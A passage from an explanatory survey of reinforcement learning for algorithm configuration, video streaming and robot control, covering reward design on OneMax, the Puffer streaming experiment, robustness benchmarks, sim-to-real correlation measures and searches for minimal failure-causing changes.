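Ordinary tuning looks for a single setting $\theta$ with the lowest average cost over problem instances, while dynamic configuration looks for a policy $\pi$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_i\left[ \text{cost}(\theta, i) \right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_i\left[ \text{cost}(\pi, i) \right]$$

A fixed setting is a policy that uses the same setting in every state, so the best policy is at least as good as the best fixed setting. But training may not find the best policy, so a learned policy can be worse than the best fixed setting.

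In one example from *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2022), a policy controls Fast Downward, a planning program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The program can use any of four rules of thumb to decide where to search next. The policy receives simple statistics about the four rules and switches between them during the search to find a plan in fewer steps.

### A genetic algorithm with a known good policy

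For most programs, nobody knows the best policy, so a learned policy that beats the default settings may still be far from optimal. Researchers therefore also study OneMax, a problem for which a good policy is known from theory.

In OneMax, an algorithm has to find a hidden string of $n$ zeros and ones. It can submit any string $x$ and receives $f(x)$, the number of positions where $x$ matches the hidden string. The fewer strings it submits, the better. A program that flips each position in turn needs only about $n$ submissions, so OneMax is useful only as a test.

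The (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm keeps one current string $x$ and repeats three steps:

1. It draws a random number, on average about $\lambda$, and makes $\lambda$ copies of $x$, each with that many random positions flipped. It keeps the best copy, $x'$.
2. It makes $\lambda$ mixtures of $x$ and $x'$, taking each position from $x'$ with probability $1/\lambda$.
3. It replaces $x$ with the best result if that result matches at least as many positions.

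Suppose $n = 100$ and only one position is still wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, the algorithm flips one or two positions at a time and takes about 170 submissions on average to correct the wrong one by chance. With $\lambda = 10$, each copy has about ten flipped positions. There is a 65% chance that at least one copy corrects the wrong position, and that copy scores higher than the others. It also has about nine new errors, but a mixture takes over only one of its ten changes on average. In about a third of these cases, one of the ten mixtures keeps the correction and none of the errors. Correcting the last position then takes about 80 submissions.

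Early in the run, a large $\lambda$ is wasteful. When half the positions are wrong, flipping a single one helps half the time. Theorists derived a policy that increases $\lambda$ as the string improves:

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n - f(x)}}$$

For $n = 100$, this gives 1.4 when half the positions are right and 10 when one is wrong. With this policy, the expected number of submissions grows in proportion to $n$, which no fixed $\lambda$ can achieve.

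### How reward and discounting affect learning

In *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained policies that receive $f(x)$ and choose $\lambda$ from the powers of two. The reward for each round was the improvement in the score minus the number of submissions $E_t$:

$$r_t = \Delta f_t - E_t$$

This seems to be the right reward. The improvements in a completed run always add up to the distance from the starting score to $n$, so the policy with the highest undiscounted total makes the fewest submissions.

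The researchers used a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which estimates the return for each possible $\lambda$ and normally picks the $\lambda$ with the highest estimate. It worked for $n = 50$, but on larger problems the policy became stuck at $\lambda = 1$, the value that requires the least computation per round.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) then examined why. The table shows the average number of submissions, divided by $n$, for the best policy each method found.

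| Policy | $n = 100$ | $n = 300$ |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 5.83 | 6.28 |
| DDQN, discount factor 0.99 | 6.44 | 8.62 |
| DDQN, no discounting | 5.50 | 6.03 |
| DDQN, shifted reward, discount factor 0.99 | 5.44 | 5.99 |
| DDQN, shifted reward, no discounting | 5.63 | 6.28 |
| PPO, discount factor 0.99 | 6.67 | 8.53 |
| Best known | 5.31 | 5.75 |

Discounting explains much of the failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than about 100 rounds away have little influence, but a run with $n = 100$ takes about 150 rounds, and larger problems take longer. A large $\lambda$ uses more submissions now but saves rounds later, so discounting undervalues it. Gigaflow used short red lights in training for the same reason. Without discounting, DDQN beat the theoretical policy at both problem sizes.

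Shifting the reward means subtracting a constant from it in every round, which encourages the agent to explore. If the constant is 5 and the discount factor is 0.99, the true returns fall by up to 500 points, so the network's initial estimates are far too high. Each $\lambda$ the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, which makes untried values look better. Adding a constant instead had the opposite effect and left the policy at about 8.6 for $n = 300$. Subtracting a constant may also help more directly, because it penalises every extra round, which favours a larger $\lambda$.

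The best constant depends on the problem size, so the researchers calculate it from the rewards in an initial phase of random actions. Using the shift without discounting made learning less stable because the true returns can then fall much further.

PPO did badly with every reward and discount factor at $n = 300$. A week-long search over seven of its hyperparameters made training steadier but did not improve the policies for larger problems. One reason is that PPO learns directly from the returns of whole runs, which vary a lot when later rewards are not discounted.

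DDQN did not always find the best policy. At $n = 2{,}000$, its policy needed 6.66 submissions per position, about the same as the theoretical policy's 6.68, while the conventional tuning program IRACE found one that needed 6.38. But IRACE used more than 200 times as many steps as DDQN.

### Transfer to larger problems

In *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave the policy control of four settings: the number of copies, the number of mixtures, and two that affect how many positions the algorithm flips and how many changes a mixture inherits. Each setting had seven possible values, which made 2,401 combinations. A network that chose each setting separately needed only 28 outputs and learned better policies when given a suitable reward and discount factor.

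For $n = 2{,}000$, the learned policy needed 5.16 submissions per position, compared with 6.68 for the theoretical policy and 5.67 for an IRACE-tuned rule that also adjusts several settings. Shifting the reward and discounting very little conflicted less clearly with four settings than with one, so the earlier advice to choose between them may not apply to other algorithms.

The researchers trained a separate network for each problem size. A network trained with $n = 500$ has never received a score above 499, so it has no basis for deciding what to do at 1,900 out of 2,000. To obtain a policy for all sizes, they plotted what the networks had learned and wrote a simple rule that behaves similarly. They then tuned its numbers on problems with $n$ up to 2,000:

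- Until about 96% of the positions are right, make one copy with a single flipped position.
- After that, set the number of copies and the average number of flips by the theoretical formula.
- Throughout, make 4.9 times as many mixtures as the formula suggests.

Mixing two strings that differ in one position reproduces one of them, which the algorithm does not submit again. For most of the run, the rule therefore amounts to flipping one random position at a time and keeping the result if it is no worse. It uses the more elaborate steps only near the end, where they help enough to justify the extra work.

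The rule needed about 4.7 submissions per position on problems up to $n = 40{,}000$, 20 times the largest size used in training or tuning. The theoretical policy needed about 6.9. The rule transfers well because it depends on the share of correct positions instead of their number. The networks themselves did not transfer, but they revealed a pattern that people could write down as a rule that does.

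OneMax is an easy test of generalisation in one respect, because its problems differ only in size. The hidden string does not affect the genetic algorithm's average performance. Most practical problems also differ in structure, which makes the choice of training problems important.

### Choosing the training problems

In *Instance Selection for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration with Reinforcement Learning*, Benjamins, Cenikj and colleagues (2024) suspected that training sets overrepresent some kinds of problem. If 90 of 100 training problems are nearly alike, a policy can achieve a high average return while doing badly on the other ten, just as the policy that braked late did when few roads were slippery.

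Their method removes near-duplicates according to how a policy behaves on them:

1. Train a policy on all the training problems.
2. Run it on each problem and record its actions and rewards.
3. Summarise each recording in a few numbers, such as its average and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones.
4. Link problems with similar summaries and select a small set that represents the rest.
5. Train again on the selected problems only, for as many steps as before.

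The researchers tested this on an artificial task, in which the policy has to follow S-shaped curves, and on controlling the step size of CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary optimiser. On both tasks, policies trained on the selected problems did better on new problems than policies trained on the full set.

On CMA-ES, the policy beat specialists trained on the test problem, although the researchers had included them as an upper limit. They suspect that the specialists got stuck in mediocre behaviour and that training on varied problems helps a policy escape it. The result also shows why a test with a known optimum is useful, since without one nobody can tell how far either kind of policy is from the best possible one. Variety does not always help. In the pole-balancing experiment described earlier, the specialists did better than the policy trained on all lengths.

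This evidence is narrow because the CMA-ES test used new versions of the same ten mathematical functions and the policy received the function's number as an input. The best way to select problems differed between the two tasks. The whole procedure takes twice as much training and cannot add a kind of problem that the original set lacks.

### Choosing the optimiser itself

A policy can also decide which optimiser to run. In *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers*, van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa (2026) trained a policy that repeatedly picks one of four optimisers and the number of steps it may take. Two follow the slope of the function, and two evolve a population of candidate solutions. When the policy switches optimisers, the new one receives the best solution so far and a typical step size, so it does not go back to large exploratory steps. The policy also receives facts known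 in advance, such as the number of variables and the amount of noise.

After training on 100 problems, the policy reached more targets on 100 new ones than any of the four optimisers alone, except with very small budgets. It also beat random switching between the same four, so the gain came from its choices and not just from using several optimisers. On one function with a wide basin full of small dips, the policy first used an evolutionary method to find the right part of the basin, then switched to a slope-following method to reach the bottom quickly.

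The researchers chose the training problems and the four optimisers, from 52 candidates, to make the choice of optimiser matter as much as possible. The policy's advantage was smaller where that choice mattered less. On one unfamiliar collection of test functions, the policy still outperformed all four optimisers. On two others, it did no better than random switching, although its performance was close to that of the best single optimiser.

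The policy chooses from a fixed set of established optimisers, which limits how badly it can do, since even a poor choice makes some progress. Methods that learn to propose solutions directly lack this protection. Van der Schelling and colleagues cite tests in which learned optimisation methods failed on unfamiliar collections of problems while classical algorithms kept working. However, adding an optimiser to the set requires retraining the policy from scratch.

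### When a bad decision only costs time

Using the wrong $\lambda$ in a genetic algorithm does not injure anyone, and the user can try more than one setting, whereas a car cannot try two ways of braking and keep the better result. A user who doesn't trust a learned policy can run it alongside the default settings, give each half of the computing time, and stop when either run finishes. This takes at most twice as long as the faster of the two would take alone.

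Tests are also much easier to repeat. Nguyen and colleagues ran their best policies 1,000 times each, whereas the humanoid tests in the previous section had 5 to 120 trials. Researchers can therefore detect differences in average performance that would be too small to show up in a robot test.

Policies still lose performance on unfamiliar problems. On a family of small neural-network training tasks, the policy of van der Schelling and colleagues began with an unsuitable optimiser and wasted part of its budget before it recovered. That matters little if each attempt takes a millisecond, but engineers also use optimisers on simulations that run for hours. Some programs also have to respond to people immediately, so the user cannot rerun them with better settings.

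### Puffer: a test on live viewers

A video streaming service, for example, divides each video into short chunks and stores every chunk in several versions, from small and blurry to large and sharp. A controller chooses which version of the next chunk to send. The viewer's device keeps a few seconds of video in reserve, and if the reserve runs out, the picture freezes.

The controller has to choose the quality of each video chunk before the connection speed is known. Suppose the reserve holds 6 seconds of video and the controller sends a sharp two-second chunk of 11 megabits. If the connection slows to 1 megabit per second, the chunk takes 11 seconds to arrive and the picture freezes for 5 seconds.

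In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested five controllers on Puffer, a free website they had built to stream live television. Puffer assigned each session to a controller at random, and viewers did not know which one they had. The main experiment ran for about eight months in 2019. The analysis covered 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing.

- The *buffer-based* controller is a simple rule that sends larger chunks when the reserve is fuller.
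- *MPC* predicts the connection speed from the last five chunks and plans several chunks ahead. A *robust* version plans more cautiously.
- *Pensieve* is a neural-network policy trained by reinforcement learning on simulated connections, which replay recorded speeds.
- *Fugu* uses the same kind of planner as MPC, but a neural network trained on Puffer's own records predicts how long each chunk will take to arrive.

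| Controller | Time frozen | Picture quality (dB) | Variation in quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| Buffer-based | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| Robust MPC | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 |

Pensieve had beaten the buffer-based rule in earlier tests by its developers. On Puffer, Pensieve's picture quality was lower than the rule's, and the difference in freezing was too small to be conclusive. Only 4% of streams froze, so even with more than two years of viewing per controller, the margin of error on each freezing figure was between 13% and 21%. Many earlier papers had reported improvements of about that size from experiments lasting hours or days.

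The comparison was not quite fair to Pensieve, because Pensieve maximises the amount of data per second while the other controllers maximise a measure of picture quality. Yan and colleagues could not adapt Pensieve to use that measure.

Fugu had the best and steadiest picture quality. Video froze less only with the robust planner, which had the worst picture quality. Viewers with Fugu also watched 5–9% longer on average. This increase came entirely from sessions of more than three hours, and the researchers do not fully understand it.

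The best evidence that the training data made the difference comes from the preprint, in which Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) also trained Fugu's predictor on an emulated network that replayed recorded connection speeds. With real viewers, this version did far worse than every other controller. It had the same design as the version trained on real data, so the emulated network must have differed from the real one in ways that affected performance.

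Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on more representative recordings, using connection speeds from Puffer, but the results were similar. One likely reason is that a recording contains only the speeds achieved by the chunks that were actually sent. Speed depends partly on chunk size, so a replay can give the wrong speed when the policy chooses a chunk of a different size.

Fugu avoids this difficulty because its network only predicts a chunk's arrival time, and the service has the true value to train on a few seconds later. Training a reinforcement learning policy requires finding out what would have happened after other choices, which takes either a realistic simulator or experiments on viewers.

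Versions of the predictor trained between February and May 2019 also did no measurably worse in August than one retrained every day. However, each version had only about four months of viewing time in this test, so only a large decline would have been detectable.

Yan and colleagues report that Pensieve's developers also found modest gains when they tested a similar controller on Facebook's video traffic. The controller increased the data rate by 1.6%, but they detected no change in freezing, even with 30 million streams.

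Puffer's controllers are software, but they have a reality gap much like a robot's. The genetic algorithm has no such gap because developers can run all of it, including the problem it solves, as often as they like. They can run a streaming program just as easily, but how well it works depends on internet connections and viewers, which they can't reproduce as easily.

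## What benchmarks measure and what they miss

Few research groups can test a policy on thousands of live viewers, as Puffer's developers did. Most compare policies on a *benchmark*, a shared set of tasks, usually simulated, with a fixed scoring method. A high score is useful to someone who wants to deploy a policy only if it predicts how well the policy will perform outside the benchmark.

### Tests that reward memorising

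For years, researchers tested most agents in the same environment they had trained in, usually an Atari video game or a simple body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Such tests show whether an algorithm can learn a difficult task, and how fast. One such test, described in *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), allows only about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games.

An agent can do well on a benchmark such as an Atari game by memorising moves, because the game starts almost the same way every time and a series of moves that worked once will usually work again. Some researchers made the games less predictable, for instance by occasionally repeating the agent's last action. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) considered such fixes superficial because the agent still met nearly identical situations.

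In one experiment, researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of game levels. Every episode began at the first level, and the agent moved to the next level each time it completed one. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers tested them on randomly chosen levels of the same games, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over.

Cobbe and colleagues created Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels. In the original protocol, agents train on 500 levels for 200 million steps. The version now commonly used takes less compute, with 200 easier levels and 25 million steps.

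With small training sets, agents did much better on the training levels than on new ones in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close this gap. In many games, adding levels beyond some point also raised the training score, which the researchers attribute to easier levels preparing the agent for harder ones. Larger networks also generalised better, and a test on a single environment would not have shown any of these effects.

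### Random levels and controllable factors

Procgen can show that a policy fails on new levels, but not why, because the researcher chooses only a seed, which determines the layout, the colours and the position of every enemy at once. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers can then vary only the number of training levels. They prefer environments with a separate setting for each factor, such as friction or gravity.

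Suppose a policy trains on friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at its normal value of 1, and on gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A tester can then ask three different things of it:

- Friction 0.5 with gravity 1 lies within the training conditions.
- Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values.
- Friction 0.2 lies outside the training range, whatever the gravity.

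Each kind of failure has a different remedy. A policy that fails only on new combinations, like the robot that failed with a familiar load in front of a familiar background, needs training in which both factors vary together. A policy that fails at friction 0.2 needs training on a wider range of friction, or an operational design domain that excludes such surfaces. A benchmark that varies only the random seed would combine these failures into one score.

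Kirk and colleagues recommend that researchers control the factors under study and let a program randomly generate the other details. They keep random generation because nobody can design thousands of varied levels by hand.

Their survey also found that benchmarks varied what was easy to change. Rearranging or recolouring objects takes less work than building a physics engine with adjustable parameters. Of 55 environments, 42 changed the starting state and 29 the observations, but only 19 changed the dynamics. This was a serious omission for cars and robots, because the dynamics include friction, mass and motor strength.

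### Suites of disturbances

The Real-World RL suite was the only environment in that survey that varied dynamics alone. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) listed nine obstacles to practical use, including delays, hidden information, safety constraints and the need to learn from few samples. They built eight of these into simulated control tasks, leaving out the need for explanations. When they combined mild versions of several obstacles, two of the leading algorithms of the time failed quickly.

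The researchers trained and scored those algorithms in the same disturbed environments. The suite therefore measured whether an algorithm could learn under difficult conditions, not whether a finished policy could withstand conditions absent from its training.

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) found that benchmarks still tended towards idealised environments that are fully observable and never change. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reported that developers of robust algorithms each tested them in their own environments, sometimes ones that suited the algorithm. It introduced a benchmark with more than 60 tasks that can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. The disturbance can be random noise, a lasting change such as a longer robot torso, or a change chosen by an adversary, which can be a large language model that reads the state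 and returns a false one. Existing algorithms often did badly on the harder tasks, even with one kind of disturbance.

### RobustRLlib

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It puts 17 robust and 6 standard algorithms into one library and tests them under 273 perturbation settings. It also compares its coverage with that of older suites, counting only what each suite's developers evaluated. The rows on shifts below follow that comparison.

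| | Real-World RL suite | Robust-Gymnasium | RobustRLlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Tasks | 4 in the main experiments | over 60 | 14 |
| Robust algorithms tested | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Shifts in observations, actions, dynamics and rewards | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Delays | yes | no | yes |
| Changed appearance or goals | no | yes | yes |
| Several shifts at once | yes | yes | yes |

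RobustRLlib is therefore the better guide to differences between algorithms, while Robust-Gymnasium covers many more tasks.

The main experiment compares 14 robust algorithms with the 6 standard ones under 220 of the settings. Half of these settings are for *online* algorithms, which learn by interacting with a simulator, and half are for *offline* ones, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. The tasks include walking, reaching, steering through a maze and driving a simple racing car. The researchers trained five policies with each algorithm, using different random seeds, then froze the weights and ran each policy for 20 episodes per setting.

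Returns on different tasks are not comparable, so the benchmark converts the mean return $\bar{R}$ to a score:

$$S = 100 \, \frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

For the walking tasks, $R_{\min}$ is the return of a policy that acts at random and $R_{\max}$ is that of an expert policy. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, these are about −20 and 3,234, so a return of 1,607 scores 50. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. Some other tasks use different reference points, such as the return of a standard algorithm in the nominal environment, so a score of 50 does not mean the same thing on every task. The overall score is an average over the settings of each factor, then over the factors in each task, and finally over tasks.

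The settings fall into four levels of severity. For the walking tasks, the mildest level changes gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. The robust algorithms led by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew, which left less room for a difference between them. The training ranges probably matter too, because this experiment's version of domain randomisation varied each walking-task parameter by up to 10%. The mildest level was therefore at the edge of its training range, and the more severe levels were outside it.

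The lead also overstates what the robust methods add, because some of them build on stronger standard algorithms than others. Three offline methods that generate imaginary future trajectories beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points, but they beat the algorithm they build on by only 2.5, which is within the margin of error. The online methods gain more, scoring 5.5 to 6.6 points above their own base algorithms. However, two of the five methods in the comparison trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues used the training lengths chosen by the methods' developers, but part of the gain may come from the extra training.

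### Which method for which shift?

Each robust method is designed for a particular kind of variation. Domain randomisation, for example, is meant for changes in dynamics, and adversarial training on distorted observations is meant for sensor errors. A developer who expects slippery roads would naturally pick a method for dynamics.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the type of shift a method was designed for was an unreliable guide to where it would perform best. Domain randomisation performed best under changed dynamics, but also under delays, which its training had not included. ATLA-SA, designed to withstand distorted observations, performed best under both observation and action errors. Among offline methods, the best performer changed with the source of shift. All but one of these comparisons used Hopper, so the ranking might well differ for a car or a robot arm. These results are a reason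 to test several methods under the shifts one expects, whatever their developers designed them for.

The researchers then combined shifts, using ranges taken from earlier work on real robots. For Hopper, they altered friction, mass and motor strength, and added motor noise, a delay of one or two control steps and an occasional push. For a simulated arm that pushes an object, they altered the physics, added sensor noise, made the timing irregular and moved the goal. The strongest online and offline methods, ATLA-SA and RORL, both fell below half their nominal score on each task. Changes in dynamics lowered scores the most. Delay alone cut the Hopper score by about two-thirds, because the one-legged robot falls when a correction comes late. Moving the goal cut the arm's score by about a quarter.

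Some current methods can handle combined shifts, as the walking robots and drones described earlier did after training on many shifts together. The two methods tested here target observation errors, and neither had trained on varied physics. Some of the ranges were also extreme, with the arm's links weighing anything from 3% to 32 times their normal mass. The result still shows that robustness to one kind of shift, even the best in a large comparison, gives little protection against a mixture the policy hasn't trained on.

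### Performance, safety and appearance

Chen and colleagues measured safety separately from performance on two simulated robot tasks. In the first, an arm had to pull a drawer open by more than 30 cm under conditions outside the training ranges. SPiDR, the method that penalises uncertain outcomes, and PPO with domain randomisation both had a success rate of 99.6%. The researchers also recorded how much the arm strained against its joint limits under each method. SPiDR stayed within the safety budget in 84% of episodes, and domain randomisation in none.

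The comparison is uneven because only SPiDR was trained with the joint limits as a constraint, but this also shows why the second measurement is needed. Training does not push a policy to stay within a limit that is missing from its objective, and a benchmark that records only whether the drawer opened would score the two policies equally. In the second task, walking with a Unitree G1 humanoid, the two policies with the highest performance scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived 20 to 80 ms late.

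In another test, a vision-language-action model controlled two simulated arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest blur. The size of the change in the image did not predict the loss in performance. Blur altered the image by only 13%, while a change in brightness altered it seven times as much but barely reduced performance. One explanation is that blur removes the fine edges the model needs to place a small battery, while a brighter image still contains them.

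The score in this test measures how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery ended up in the mouse. A policy that inserted the battery by a different route would lose points, while one that followed the recording closely but missed by a few millimetres would lose very few.

One strength of the test is that its severity scales mark the delay (83 ms) and command noise that the researchers measured on the real robot. Both fall at the second of the four levels, so readers can tell which results apply to ordinary conditions and which to unusually bad ones. Most benchmarks choose severities by convention, which leaves it unclear whether a 30-point drop at the highest level is cause for concern.

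### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

All of these suites run in simulators. Of the Rubik's cube project's two block-turning policies, the one that scored higher in simulation did far worse on the real hand. To find out whether a simulator can be trusted to choose between policies, researchers run several policies in simulation and on the real machine and compare the results.

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, which Aljalbout and colleagues call the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. It is 1 if real success rates plotted against simulated ones lie on a rising straight line. As *SimFoundry* (2026) notes, it does not directly measure whether the simulator ranks the policies correctly. Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 80% and 85% of real trials, and in 25%, 86% and 82% of simulated ones. The Pearson correlation is 0.99, yet the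 policy that ranks first in simulation ranks second in reality.

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order. With $n$ policies and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s rank in simulation and its rank in reality. In the example, two policies have swapped places, so $\rho = 0.5$.

Swapping two policies in a ranking matters more when their real success rates are further apart. *Mean maximum rank violation* accounts for this. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. Here it is only 0.03, because the real success rates of the two swapped policies differ by only five percentage points.

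A simulator can also rank every policy correctly and still overestimate success rates. If it adds 20 points to every policy's success rate, both correlations are perfect, but a policy that succeeds 95% of the time in simulation succeeds only 75% of the time in reality. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which simulates a surgical robot, therefore also uses the average of simulated minus real success rates. Developers can tolerate such a bias if they only need to choose between policies, but not if they need to know whether a policy is good enough to use.

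The comparison is fairer if each simulated trial starts from the same situation as a real one, because otherwise one policy may score higher by getting easier starting positions. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) paired trials this way for eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator, a video-generating network, used the first images from the robot's four cameras to predict what would happen next, and it ranked the policies accurately. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used 20 paired starts per task and also found strong correlations between simulated and real results, though the simulated scores were slightly too high. Twenty trials leave a lot of uncertainty, since a robot that succeeds in ten of them has a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73% for its true success rate.

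### Recent results for robot arms

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators on the same five vision-language-action models. The researchers ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials on nine tabletop tasks, varying the images, scene layout, instruction wording or objects. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested a video-generating simulator against a public ranking of eight policies on real robots.

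| Simulator | Policies | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 5 | 0.402 | 0.400 |
| VLA-Arena | 5 | 0.725 | 0.575 |
| REALM | 5 | 0.785 | 0.700 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the policies in it | 5 | 0.878 | 0.875 |
| RoboWorld | 8 | 0.989 | 0.970 |

The values in the first four rows are averages over the kinds of change, and the individual values vary widely. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed ($\rho = 1$) but no better than chance when the images changed ($\rho = 0$). A simulator that predicts one kind of robustness well can therefore be useless for predicting another.

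The figures are also less precise than their three decimals imply. Five policies can be ranked in only 120 ways, and a random ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more with the real one about 12% of the time. The real ranking is also uncertain, because it rests on about 45 trials per policy for each kind of change. Policies whose true success rates differ by a few percentage points could easily swap places if someone repeated the real trials, so even a perfect simulator would not always score 1.

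The policies had never seen the simulator's graphics, and some did badly for that reason alone. A small amount of fine-tuning in REALM fixed this. The researchers warn that too much fine-tuning can make a policy repeat fixed movements and hide how well it generalises.

In the real trials, unfamiliar objects hurt performance the most, followed by changed layouts, and altered images did almost the least harm. Blur was very harmful in the battery test, but the two studies used different tasks and severities, and inserting a small battery probably needs sharper images than putting a banana in a box. The real trials are still a good reason not to treat blur as the main weakness of such models in general.

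High correlations are easier to get when the policies differ greatly in ability, since even a crude simulator can tell a very good policy from a very bad one. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulation with reality on a single task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both and a third failed in both. This agreement doesn't show that the simulator could distinguish between two good policies.

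Pooling several tasks has a similar effect. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 over three tasks, and *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 method-task pairs. Suppose methods A and B succeed in 95% and 90% of simulated trials on an easy task, and in 20% and 15% on a hard one. In real trials, they succeed in 88% and 93% on the easy task, and in 12% and 18% on the hard one. The pooled correlation is 0.99 because both simulated and real success rates are much lower on the hard task, but the simulation ranks the two methods in the wrong order on each task. *H2RBench* also checks the order of methods within each task, which would reveal this problem.

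Most of the policies in these studies learned by imitating demonstrations and had little or no training in the simulator used to test them. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has often trained for billions of steps in its simulator and may have found the simulator's errors, as the robotic fish did. Its score there can be far too high even if the simulator ranks imitation policies perfectly. Testing it in a second, independently built simulator removes some of this advantage, though the two simulators may share simplifications.

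### How averages hide rare failures

Suppose a benchmark averages over 220 equally weighted settings. One policy scores 0 on a wet road at night and 100 in every other setting, for an average of 99.5. Another scores 97 everywhere. The benchmark ranks the first policy higher, though few people would want to ride with it on a wet road at night. Aljalbout and colleagues similarly point out that two policies with equal success rates can fail in different ways, only one of which may be dangerous.

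Publishing the worst setting's score alongside the average helps. But with only a few episodes per setting, the lowest of 220 scores is partly bad luck, so testers should run the worst settings again before drawing conclusions. No summary can show a failure that never occurred in the test. If a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes, a 20-episode test will miss the failure 98% of the time. For the same reason, it is hard to demonstrate a car's safety by driving it.

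### Searching for the smallest failure

Testers can find failures with far fewer runs by searching for them deliberately. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) search for the smallest change to the nominal environment that makes a trained policy break a stated requirement. They focus on small changes because these are more likely in practice and because nobody expects a policy to survive arbitrarily large ones.

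The requirement has to be precise enough for a computer to measure. In one of their examples, a small simulated car must always stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. For each run, the program calculates a margin $\rho$ (unrelated to the rank correlation), which is positive if the car met the requirement and negative if it did not. For the braking car, the margin could be the distance left to the lorry. A margin is more useful than a pass or fail, because a car that stops 10 cm short has passed but is clearly close to failing. If $\delta_0$ stands for the nominal parameters and $\delta$ for the changed ones, the search solves

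$$\min_{\delta} \; \| \delta - \delta_0 \| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\text{runs}} \rho(\delta) < 0$$

For the braking car, such a search can find a collision caused by two changes together, each milder than one the car withstood alone. The policy that brakes fully 20 m before the lorry withstood a drop in friction from 0.8 to 0.6 or a delay of 0.3 s, but not both. If a friction loss of 0.2 counts as much as a delay of 0.3 s, the smallest change that causes a collision is a drop in friction to about 0.66 combined with a delay of about 0.18 s.

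Zhang and colleagues run one search inside another. The outer search proposes a change to the parameters, and the inner search looks for the run with the smallest margin under that change, for example by varying the starting position. The outer search then uses the result to propose better changes. Both can use CMA-ES, the evolutionary optimiser from the previous section. With 100 outer attempts and 100 inner attempts for each, the method takes up to 10,000 simulated runs.

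The researchers tested the nested search on six simulated systems and found failures in all of them. An existing tool that searches for everything at once found none for a lunar lander and could not represent the changes they wanted for another system. Where both methods worked, the nested search found failures caused by smaller changes to the environment. In four of the six systems, it found failures at still smaller changes when the outer search was guided by how much the policy's worst run differed from its worst run in the nominal environment. Policies that could both have had excellent nominal scores differed widely in robustness. On the paper's normalised scale, the lunar lander failed after a change of only 0.02, while a pole-balancing cart withstood every change the search tried up to 0.26.

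Which failure is nearest depends on how testers measure distance. If delays of 0.18 s are common and a friction of 0.66 is rare, the nearest failure on this scale may not be the most likely one. Testers with data on real conditions can weight the parameters to account for this. The search also covers only the parameters that testers included, and finding no failures in 10,000 runs does not prove that none exist.

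A failure found in simulation may be the simulator's error, so engineers should reproduce it on the real machine where they can do so safely, for instance with a foam block in place of a lorry. If the failure is real, they can add the condition that caused it to the training set or build a monitor that warns when the car approaches that condition. After retraining, they need to run the search again from scratch, because the old failure is now in the training data and passing the same test may only show that the policy has memorised it.

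## What deployment on public roads and in workplaces demands

A long drive without a crash puts an upper limit on how often a policy could be failing, and this limit is easy to calculate. Like a search that finds no failures, though, the drive does not prove that the policy is safe.

### What a clean record proves

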